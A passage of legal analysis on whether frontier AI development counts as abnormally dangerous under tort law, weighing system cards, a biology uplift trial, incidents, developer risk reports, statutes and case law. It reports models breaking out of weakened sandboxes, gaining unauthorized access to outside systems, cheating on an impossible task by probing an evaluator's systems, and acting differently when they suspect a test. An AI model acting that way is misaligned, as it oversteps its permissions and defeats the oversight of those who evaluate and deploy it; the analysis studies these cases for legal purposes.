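A plaintiff whose forecasting expert is excluded under Rule 702 can still prove a good deal about AI's dangers with developers' pre-release tests, researchers' experiments with volunteers, and accidents that engineers observed. Much of this evidence concerns the defendant's own models, whereas the surveys cover AI as a whole. But it usually shows only that a harm is possible, or that a model once came close to causing it, so the plaintiff must still prove that the risk is highly significant.

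### Tests of ability and behavior

Developers report test results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. In a capability test, evaluators give the model a difficult or dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. In a propensity test, they give it an ordinary task and see whether it goes beyond what it was authorized to do. A plaintiff alleging misuse mainly needs evidence of capability, because the harmful intent comes from the user. The hospital families also need evidence of propensity, because nobody told the agent to take over the servers.

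Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. Anthropic released it with extra biological safeguards. In a suit against Anthropic, this would be strong evidence that weapons misuse was foreseeable. Anthropic would reply that it classified the model this way as a precaution, and that the safeguards are the reasonable care that the legal test assumes. The classification also gives no probability that a customer will try to build a weapon, or will succeed.

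Anthropic reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

METR, an outside evaluator, also tested Mythos 5.2 and found it a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research (METR 2026). METR took no payment for this work, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off, and Anthropic then published it in its own system card. If Anthropic offers the summary in court, a plaintiff will point out that the company could influence the wording. Anthropic will also find it hard to disown the summary if the plaintiff offers it, because Anthropic had the chance to edit it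 and chose to publish it.

The propensity results are closer to the hospital case. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A plaintiff would argue that a leading developer had built a model that overstepped in more than a third of scenarios, and the developer would reply that the fall to 3.1 percent shows that care works. Neither figure is a real-world rate, because the evaluators had weakened the barriers.

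Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes a good score harder to interpret. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. Using tools that partly reveal a model's internal states, investigators found that in 43 percent of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

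How much an audit understates the danger could depend heavily on how often the model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose auditors catch a model misbehaving in 2 percent of runs, and that it never misbehaves when it acts on such a suspicion. If it acts on one in 43 percent of runs, its rate of misbehavior in the rest is 2 ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5 percent, so the audit understates the danger, but not enormously. If it acts on one in 96 percent of runs, the rate in the rest is 2 ÷ 0.04, or 50 percent.

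The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering that possibility is much weaker than acting on it, so the 50 percent is not an estimate for this model. Still, a judge should be slow to accept a reassuring score from a model that nearly always considers that it might be in a test, unless the developer can show that this makes little difference. Discrediting the score would not prove that the model is dangerous.

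### A trial in a real laboratory

A randomized trial can test directly whether a model that knows a great deal about biology also makes its users more dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

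Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This result strongly favors developers. Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

But the trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

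Other results from the trial favor the plaintiff. Of the volunteers with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 percent.

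The 85.5 percent figure matters in court because it easily meets the preponderance standard, even though a scientist would not claim an effect from a result that wasn't statistically significant. The developer's best reply is that the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few volunteers had finished, and that a small improvement on laboratory tasks falls far short of proving a highly significant risk of a pandemic. The volunteers didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

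Before the trial's results came out, a panel of specialists and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. They overestimated both rates and expected a large effect that didn't appear. The biosecurity experts had forecast a higher risk of an epidemic if AI became skilled enough at laboratory troubleshooting, and o3, one of the models available to the volunteers, had met that condition. A developer can argue that those experts confused doing well on a test with helping people do laboratory work. The plaintiff can answer that the trial was too small to prove the experts wrong.

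There is little evidence about later models. GPT-5 arrived when the trial had about two weeks left, and everything released since is untested on these tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, because models, tools and users will all improve. A developer who cited the trial to defend a model released in late 2026 would therefore be claiming more than it supports. But the plaintiff can't assume that newer models help much more. If the difficulty lies in sterile technique and steady hands, a better chatbot may not remove it. To find out, someone would have to run the trial again with current models and more volunteers.

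Results are quite different for biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of such tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

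The hospital families could use this contrast. Their relatives died because an agent acted through computers, so no person had to carry out the harmful act. A developer can credibly cite the laboratory trial in answer to a claim about pathogens, but not in answer to a claim about servers.

### Incidents

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from the same year in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

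During a test at AISI, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests in response and was ready to resume most of its testing by October 1. In another case, according to AISI, a model given an accidentally impossible task tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

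These incidents prove, as test scores can't, that models acted on real systems without the people in charge intending it, and that the barriers failed. Because the incidents have already happened, a court doesn't need an expert to forecast them. But no one died in any of them, and a court would still need evidence of how a stolen password could lead to a catastrophe.

The rate of incidents also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After a fourth incident came to light, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. That makes four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, which is the rate a developer will prefer. The plaintiff will say that most of those runs gave the model no chance to break into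 anything, and that only runs in which the connection was live by mistake should count. There may have been few such runs, so the rate could be far higher than one in 47,000. The plaintiff should ask in discovery how many there were.

The defense's natural explanation for most of these cases is that somebody made a mistake. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that released models have. If better configuration would have prevented the harm, reasonable care controls the risk, and the proper claim is negligence.

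The plaintiff can reply that people keep making these mistakes while trying hard to avoid them. AISI is a government security body with no product to sell, and it still lost control of its agents. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. These failures are decent evidence that careful organizations can't yet contain these systems reliably. The evidence would be stronger if incidents continued after OpenAI and AISI's autumn repairs, and weaker if they stopped.

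The repairs might not be admissible. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from proving negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning by citing safety measures that the defendant took after an injury. Abnormal danger isn't on that list, though a judge might extend the rule's reasoning to it. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury in the suit, so families whose relatives died in 2027 could cite OpenAI's 2026 pause as evidence that the company already knew containment could fail.

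Porcaro (2026), a law professor, thinks the incidents are nearly enough by themselves. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, he argues from OpenAI's breaches of Hugging Face and other services in July. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Porcaro infers that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and asks why it shouldn't count as ultrahazardous. But "some" risk isn't enough under the Third Restatement, which requires the risk to be highly significant.

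Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical harm, and that the data reported stolen in July, answers to a test of hacking ability, was fairly harmless. The hospital deaths are plainly physical harm, so the families could use the July breaches to show how such an event begins.

### The developer's own risk reports

Developers also write formal assessments of the risk of catastrophe, which may be the most valuable documents a plaintiff can get. They cover the defendant's own models and describe the risk that remains after the company's safeguards, which is close to the risk at issue under the Third Restatement. They also avoid the hearsay problem that defeated Stuart Russell's use of other people's numbers, because under Rule 801 a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it. This works only against the company that made the statement,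 so Anthropic's report would not count as an admission by OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. The third is that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all situations without the company knowing. Four separate arguments support this claim, but Anthropic concludes from each one alone only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The sixth claim is that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

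A cross-examiner could question those adverbs at length. The four arguments can together give strong grounds for confidence if they are independent, even if each is modest, but they give much less if they all fail when a model is good at recognizing tests. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include that this awareness may be more common than it believes and that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

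In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. A plaintiff will present this as Anthropic admitting that its models are more dangerous than it had thought. Anthropic will say that the risk is still low, and that a careful company revises its assessments after bad news.

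The plaintiff's lawyer should then ask what "low" means. It could mean one in 100 or one in 100,000, and a one-in-100 risk of a catastrophe that kills thousands of people might well be highly significant. If an employee gave a number under oath, the plaintiff could use it without hiring a forecaster. If the employee refused, the developer would have trouble arguing that its assessment proves the risk is small.

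The reports leave gaps in a plaintiff's evidence that depend on which activity the plaintiff chose. In the August report, Anthropic considers a catastrophe less likely to come through customers' use than through use inside the company, at least for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or expects only in certain situations. This helps a plaintiff who defines the activity as training or internal use, but it weakens the case of the hospital families, who complain of a released product.

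Discovery should produce more than the public versions of companies' reports. Published reports may leave out passages for security or commercial reasons, and a court can require a company to hand over the full text under a confidentiality order. Drafts and corrections can also be revealing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, includes a correction dated April 10 clarifying that adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the company's monitoring system.

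OpenAI now also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A plaintiff can challenge the assumptions in a safety case. Suppose the hospital developer's safety case assumed that monitors would stop a runaway agent within a minute, but the logs show that one ran for an hour. The plaintiff has then disproved the developer's main reason for thinking the risk was low. The risk may still have been low for other reasons, so the plaintiff also needs to show how often the assumption fails.

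*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. That seems right for negligence, where a good record shows that the developer took care. But in an abnormal-danger claim, a frank report can help the plaintiff get the activity classified as abnormally dangerous. Developers may respond by writing less, or by having lawyers commission the analysis so that they can claim privilege, so a judge who finds only bland documents shouldn't assume that the people who wrote them saw no danger.

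### Multiplying through a chain

Tests and incidents each cover one part of how a catastrophe could happen. A quantitative risk model, like the engineer's for the hospital disaster, combines the parts. The best-known published example for AI is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which covers the period to 2070.

| Step, assuming the ones before it | Probability | Product so far |
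|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
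| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent. For a plaintiff, the fourth row is more useful than the last, because a trillion dollars of damage is a catastrophe by any legal definition. The chain puts the probability of that damage at 13.5 percent, and the plaintiff does not need to argue about extinction to use it.

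The developer will correctly say that this is a forecast in six parts. Nobody measured the 65 percent or the 40 percent. Small changes to each step also change the result considerably. Subtracting ten percentage points from every step lowers the final figure from 5.1 to about 1.6 percent, and adding ten to each, with the last step capped at 100, raises it to about 12.7 percent. Critics of such chains also object that people tend to underestimate the probability of later steps because they don't really imagine that the earlier ones have happened. That would make the final figure too low, as would leaving out other routes to the same disaster.

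A chain of estimates becomes better evidence as measurements replace guesses. Before the laboratory trial, an analyst modeling a novice with a chatbot might have used the forecasters' estimate of 27 percent for completing the core work. The observed rate was 5.2 percent, which would lower every later figure in the chain by a factor of about five. A measurement could also raise the final figure. But most of Carlsmith's steps concern events that will happen once or never, so nobody can measure them this way.

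### Regulation in place of proof

In some states, a plaintiff may be able to skip much of this work by pointing to a statute. The Supreme Court of Oregon held in *Koos* that abnormal danger "need not be proved by evidence" if stringent safety regulations already recognize it. The judges had used similar reasoning in two cases about crop spraying.

The Oregon Supreme Court decided *Loe Et Ux v. Lenhard* (1961) after a defoliant drifted from an airplane onto a neighbor's crops. The court counted twenty-four jurisdictions, including Oregon, with laws on spraying herbicides from the air. Most required sprayers to pass a licensing examination and show that they could pay for damage. Parts of Texas banned aerial spraying of the herbicide 2,4-D. The court concluded that legislators who had considered the matter had recognized the danger.

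The same herbicide, 2,4-D, destroyed a mint crop in *Bella v. Aurora Air, Inc* (1977), an Oregon Supreme Court case. *Koos* explains that the judges relied on a statute to conclude specifically that spraying 2,4-D was abnormally dangerous. The Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes Annotations* summarize the ruling as covering aerial spraying of 2,4-D near broadleaf crops. A law that singles out a particular danger seems to be stronger evidence than a general one.

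*Koos* also limits the use of regulation as evidence of exceptional danger. The Supreme Court of Oregon pointed out that governments require precautions against many routine risks. If every license or safety rule implied exceptional danger, strict liability would become the normal rule for much of modern life. A judge therefore has to examine each set of regulations separately, and the parties may dispute what degree of danger it recognizes. The regulation must also address the danger at issue in the case. Oregon regulated field burning partly to limit smoke, and the court gave those provisions no weight because the case was about an escaped fire.

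Controls on fire itself persuaded them. A farmer needed permission for the burn, a fire official could refuse it to protect life or property, and the official set conditions to stop the fire from spreading. Even then, the court said that these rules "reinforce" a conclusion it had reached on other grounds, including a fire chief's testimony that about one fire in eight escaped. The evidence in *Loe* also included testimony about what the spray did to plants. Neither court had to decide whether a statute would be enough without other evidence.

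Classification is still worth seeking, because once a court has classified an activity as abnormally dangerous, later plaintiffs have little to prove about its danger. The Oregon Court of Appeals (1988) revived a strict liability claim in which the plaintiff alleged little more than that the defendant had sprayed a poisonous herbicide and damaged the plaintiff's trees.

Other states may not follow Oregon. The *50 State Survey* (2020), which covers liability for crop spraying, quotes a 1976 Alabama decision in which the court expressly refused to call crop dusting ultrahazardous.

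### Whether the AI laws are stringent enough

Three laws are obvious candidates. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will soon take effect. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| | Permission needed beforehand | What officials can do | How the law describes the danger |
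|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon field burning (*Koos*) | yes | refuse a burn or set conditions | an escaped fire is initial evidence that the burning was unsafe |
| Aerial spraying (*Loe*) | in most jurisdictions with such laws, a license | in Arkansas, restrict a chemical after a hearing | in Arkansas, a chemical can be "dangerous to persons, plants, or animals" |
| SB 53 | no | seek civil penalties | a "foreseeable and material risk" that developers must assess |
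| RAISE Act | no | seek civil penalties | nearly the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | no | impose fines, or order a model's restriction or withdrawal | "systemic risk", presumed above a set amount of training computation |

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They write the framework themselves, and no official has to approve a model before release. A developer could fairly argue that the law is closer to a record-keeping duty than to a fire chief's power to forbid a burn.

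The statute's wording doesn't establish that catastrophe is likely either. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms, and requires developers to look for it without declaring that they will find it. "Material" also sounds weaker than "highly significant". The legislature expressed concern in its findings about catastrophe if developers don't take careful and reasonable precautions. This suggests that precautions might be enough, and the plaintiff has to prove that they aren't.

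The developer can add that California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The plaintiff can answer that a state doesn't require reports on dozens of deaths from activities it considers ordinary. This argument is good on severity and foreseeability but weak on likelihood, since a legislature may want reports because it doesn't know how likely the harm is.

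The RAISE Act adds little beyond a second state. That could matter slightly because the Oregon Supreme Court counted laws across the country, but two states are far fewer than twenty-four.

The EU AI Act comes closer to stringent regulation. Developers of the largest models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order a model off the market. But as Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold measures the model's size and does not measure how often such models cause harm. Kierans and colleagues treat the Act as support for wider duties of care, which is a negligence argument. An American judge would also be free to ignore a European statute, and the laws in *Loe* were all American.

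Probably none of the three laws would meet the standard in *Koos* by itself. A judge could still use them to confirm a finding that rested on incidents or test results, much as the judges in *Koos* used the fire statutes. The developer can't escape liability by showing that it complied. The Supreme Court of Oregon held that permission to carry on a dangerous activity doesn't determine who pays for the harm it causes.

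Federal law could weaken the argument. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute seems to displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Congress passed one, the plaintiff could still cite the displaced laws as evidence of what two legislatures thought. A federal statute that also displaced state tort claims would be a bigger problem, because it would end the case however well the plaintiff had proved the risk.

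### Declaring the activity dangerous

A legislature can settle by statute whether frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous. Section 5(a) of the Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is "an abnormally dangerous activity within the meaning of the common law". A court would then no longer consider how likely a catastrophe was, whether reasonable care could prevent it or whether the activity was in common use. The bill's findings assert a high degree of risk that care can't eliminate, without giving a figure or citing a study.

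A legislature wouldn't need a forecast to regulate frontier AI. Courts generally uphold economic legislation if it has a rational basis, which is much easier to show than a probability of catastrophe in a contested trial. A developer would have to present its surveys and trial results to the legislature before the vote.

The injured person would still have to prove that the defendant carried out a training run above a threshold and that the model caused harm that meets the bill's definition of catastrophic. The draft puts the threshold in brackets, at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, so that each state can choose its own. Causation could be hard to establish if several systems were involved, though the bill makes every frontier developer in the chain liable for the whole loss and lets them divide it among themselves afterwards. The bill also rules out the defense that the model acted autonomously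 or contrary to its design, which the hospital developer would want to raise.

The designation might reach further than the rest of the bill. Section 5(b) creates strict liability only for catastrophic harm, and thirty deaths fall short of the threshold of 100. But section 5(a) describes the activity without a threshold, and section 8 preserves every existing common law claim. If their state enacted the bill, the hospital families could bring an ordinary claim for abnormal danger and argue that the legislature had already decided the hardest part of it. The developer would reply that the bill's stated purpose is to impose liability for catastrophic harm, and that a legislature which chose a threshold of 100 deaths didn't intend section 5(a) to bypass it.

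## Arguing that a small probability is enough

Where no legislature has declared frontier AI dangerous, a plaintiff has to persuade a judge that the risk is high or highly significant, and some of the best-known estimates for the worst outcomes are small. The superforecasters' 2022 median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. The plaintiff can answer that danger depends on severity as well as likelihood, so something can be very dangerous even if the harm will probably never happen. Few people would board a plane that had a 1 percent chance of crashing, even though the same chance of rain wouldn't stop them from having a picnic.

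Some courts have accepted this argument, mostly for fires and explosions. But if the argument had no limits, almost every activity would count as abnormally dangerous, so a plaintiff who uses it also has to explain its limits.

### The Oregon cases

In *McLane v. Northwest Natural Gas Company* (1970), a man was preparing to insulate a new tank at a gas storage site in Portland when gas leaked into it from elsewhere on the site and exploded, killing him. The trial judge dismissed his family's claim, reasoning that a careful company runs only a minimal risk of fire or explosion. Justice Holman, writing for the Oregon Supreme Court, agreed that accidents were infrequent but pointed out that they could be lethal. He suspected that "a blending process goes on", in which the graver the harm, the less likely it needs to be. The court revived the claim and classed storing large amounts of natural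 gas in a populated area as abnormally dangerous.

Holman also explained why rarity can't be a complete defense. If gas tanks exploded often, it would be negligent to keep them at all, and the victims wouldn't need strict liability. The accidents that call for strict liability will therefore nearly always be rare. A developer who says that no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe makes much the same argument as the gas company.

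In *Bella* (1977), the case about the ruined mint crop, the Supreme Court of Oregon observed that the word "danger" combines a factual judgment about the probability of harm with a value judgment about its gravity. If the harm is very serious, a low probability can be enough to make an activity dangerous. The court added that a moderate threat to economic activities can also qualify if the activity posing it carries "a substantially uncontrollable likelihood" of sometimes causing damage.

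The converse may be more useful to many AI plaintiffs. If agents regularly exceed their permissions and nobody can reliably stop them, a factory owner whose machines were wrecked by an agent could rely on how often this happens, without arguing about extinction.

The clearest statement of the rule is in *Koos* (1982), the field-burning case, where the Supreme Court of Oregon said that "a slight likelihood" of lethal or highly destructive harm is enough. A developer will say that the court didn't need to go that far, because about one field fire in eight escaped, which isn't slight. *McLane* is better authority on this point because the court there had to decide whether a rare accident could count. But that court put no number on the gas company's risk, so neither case shows how small a "slight" likelihood can be.

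The evidence of severity in *Koos* was thin too. The Court of Appeals, which heard the case first, conceded that the evidence didn't show how severe the harm from a field fire could be, and relied on common sense instead. That was reasonable for fire, but common sense is much less help in judging whether an AI system could escape its developer's control and what it would do next.

### Nuclear activity

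Lawyers usually cite comment g to section 520 of the Second Restatement for the same idea. On the usual reading, a nuclear explosion would be so destructive that an activity risking one can be abnormally dangerous even if the explosion is unlikely. The Third Restatement combines likelihood and severity in a single phrase, so a plaintiff can argue that "highly significant" describes both together. The plaintiff will also want court decisions about real nuclear businesses.

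In *Bennett v. Mallinckrodt* (1985), people who worked next to a plant that processed radioactive drugs said that its emissions had injured them. The trial court dismissed the suit, but the Missouri Court of Appeals revived it. The appeals court ruled that the nuclear industry may be ultrahazardous and told the trial judge to apply the Second Restatement's tests. So the court still treated the classification as open forty years after the first atomic bomb. The case was also about low-level radiation, which is very different from an explosion.

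The plaintiffs in *Bennett* also wanted compensation for their increased chance of getting cancer. The court refused, because a mathematical probability of future injury was not enough for that claim. A small chance of catastrophe from AI might help to classify the activity, but people merely exposed to that chance would probably also have trouble getting compensation for it.

Congress had legislated on nuclear accidents rather than leave them to the common law. As the Missouri Court of Appeals recounts, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required certain nuclear licensees to buy insurance, added a government indemnity and capped their total liability. In 1966 Congress also required the indemnified operators to give up certain defenses after an extraordinary accident, because of fears that courts in many states would make radiation victims prove negligence. A developer can fairly say that if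 legislators doubted whether state courts would impose strict liability for a reactor, a trial judge should hesitate to impose it for software. The plaintiff can reply that Congress treated a remote disaster as a serious danger while the private industry was still getting started.

### A tank car and a gasoline truck

The best-known decision on the other side is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) sets out the facts and the reasoning of the trial and appeals courts. In January 1979, a railroad tank car began to leak acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, at a yard in Chicago's southern suburbs. Nobody was hurt, but about three thousand residents had to leave their homes, and the state ordered the railroad that owned the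 yard to clean up the site, which cost just under $1 million. The railroad sued Cyanamid, which had made the chemical, leased the car and filled it.

The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable because care could not remove all risk of a spill and a spill could do great harm, which is close to the reasoning in *McLane*. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, reversed. He suggested starting with factor (c), the effect of care, and reasoned that if negligence law can control a hazard, nothing stricter is needed. This leak had happened because somebody was careless, and the danger of a spill from a carefully maintained car was "negligible".

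Posner and Holman both looked at the risk that remains after reasonable care, but they differed over what to do when that risk is tiny and the possible harm is great. Holman let the severity of the harm make up for its low probability. In Sykes's account, Posner accepted that a more severe accident strengthens the case for strict liability, but he saw no compelling reason to impose it once he had found the remaining danger negligible. A developer will ask the court to treat its own remaining risk the way Posner did.

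The plaintiff can still use parts of Posner's opinion. His model case for strict liability was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the crop. Ballooning qualified partly because "the technology of care" was not yet good enough to prevent such accidents. This reasoning fits AI agents better than tank cars, because people know how to maintain a tank car but have no established method that reliably keeps an agent within its permissions. Posner also valued strict liability because it gives people a reason to move or cut back an activity that care can't make safe. An AI developer could respond by keeping its agents out of hospitals.

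Sykes thinks the outcome was sensible but criticizes the Restatement's factors. He suggests the court could more comfortably have dismissed the claim on the ground that the railroad had assumed the risk. The railroad was in the same line of activity as Cyanamid and part of the same chain of contracts. The hospital patients were in no such position, so a judge who preferred Sykes's explanation would have less reason to apply the case to them.

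In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), the Washington Supreme Court reached the opposite result for gasoline. A trailer carrying 4,800 gallons broke loose from a truck and landed on the road below, where Carol House, 17, drove into the spilled gasoline and died in the fire. The jury apparently found no negligence. The driver had taken that route about fifty times without incident, and the owner had regularly serviced the vehicle. The court still held that hauling gasoline as freight is abnormally dangerous. It found "a high degree of risk" without citing a figure for how often trailers break loose, and reasoned mainly from what can happen after a spill, when the hazard to others is "almost beyond calculation".

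The year before, the same court had refused to apply strict liability to a burst water main in Seattle. The system had never broken before except in an earthquake, and the hazard was comparatively minor. The difference in severity probably best explains why a good safety record helped the owner of the water main but not the gasoline company.

The judges in *Siegler* also worried about proof, because a gasoline fire usually destroys the evidence of what caused it. Posner distinguished the case on that ground, since the acrylonitrile had leaked without exploding. An AI accident could resemble either case. The hospital agent's logs might record exactly which servers it shut down and when. But if even the developer's engineers can't explain why the model acted as it did, the families may find carelessness as hard to prove as House's family did.

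One concurring judge in *Siegler* would have limited the rule to escapes that no outside force appeared to have caused. That limit would suit the hospital families but hurt a plaintiff whose relatives died because a terrorist used a model to make a virus.

### Parallels outside American tort law

The English courts still apply *Rylands*, and one of their leading modern decisions contains wording that would help a plaintiff in an AI case. In *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), decided by the House of Lords, a water pipe failed in a block of 66 flats without anyone's negligence. The escaping water caused an embankment to collapse, which left a high-pressure gas main unsupported. The gas company repaired the damage and sued the council for the cost. Under Lord Bingham's wording, the chance of an escape hardly matters. He said that the defendant must have done something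 that creates an exceptionally high danger if there is an escape, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be".

The rest of his speech is less encouraging. Bingham said that the danger test should not be at all easy to satisfy. Piping water to flats is routine, so the gas company lost, even though the gas main might have cracked, with potentially devastating consequences. This suggests that the thing that escapes must be exceptionally dangerous in itself. A developer could compare its model to the water, which became a serious threat only because of what it happened to reach. Bingham also confined the rule to damage to interests in land, which would defeat the hospital families in England. He thought that imposing strict liability for high-risk operations should usually be left to Parliament.

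A closer parallel is *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), an American case about lead in gasoline. Congress had let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, which the agency read as posing a significant risk of harm. The manufacturer Ethyl argued that the harm had to be at least probable. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, holding that the more severe a harm would be, the less likely it has to be to endanger the public. The court relied on a case about mining waste in Lake Superior, in which another court had found danger based on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that drinking the waste might cause cancer.

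This is almost the same principle as in *Koos*, but the judges in *Ethyl* were reviewing an agency's decision under a statute that they read as precautionary. They accepted that an agency assessing risks at the frontiers of science must give adequate reasons but need not make the kind of findings a court makes after a trial. A tort plaintiff has no agency judgment to rely on and must prove the probability by a preponderance of the evidence.

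The plaintiff has one argument for asking less of tort plaintiffs than of regulators. The EPA was restricting a product before anyone had proved that it caused harm, whereas the Supreme Court of Oregon explained in *Koos* that a damages suit decides only who pays for harm already done. That distinction may not reassure a developer facing damages for mass death.

### What multiplication proves

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction gives

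0.0038 × 8.2 billion ≈ 31 million expected deaths.

An expected number is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here there is a 99.62 percent chance that AI causes no extinction and a 0.38 percent chance that everyone dies.

The expected death toll remains large even if a developer's lawyer divides the risk among individual releases. If the risk is spread evenly over 74 years, five companies and four releases a year, each release has about a one in 390,000 chance of causing extinction, or about 21,000 expected deaths. The engineer's invented model of a hospital disaster gave a 2 percent chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If 51 people were harmed, that would be about one expected casualty. Measured by expected casualties, the extinction risk from a single release is therefore about 20,000 times as bad, although most judges would probably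 find the hospital disaster much easier to take seriously.

The trouble with this method is that it works for almost any probability. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means about eight expected deaths. Someone could claim that a new strain of wheat or a physics experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world, and it would be very hard to prove them wrong.

*Koos* can serve as a rough benchmark. A one-in-eight chance of losing $8,017 is an expected loss of about $1,000 per fire. If an expected loss of $1,000 makes an activity abnormally dangerous, and a life is worth $10 million, then a risk of extinction, meaning the death of all 8 billion people, would qualify at a probability of about one in 80 trillion. The $1,000 figure leaves out the risk of death, which the Oregon judges had in mind. But even if the true expected loss from a field fire were a thousand times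 larger, the threshold would be one in 80 billion.

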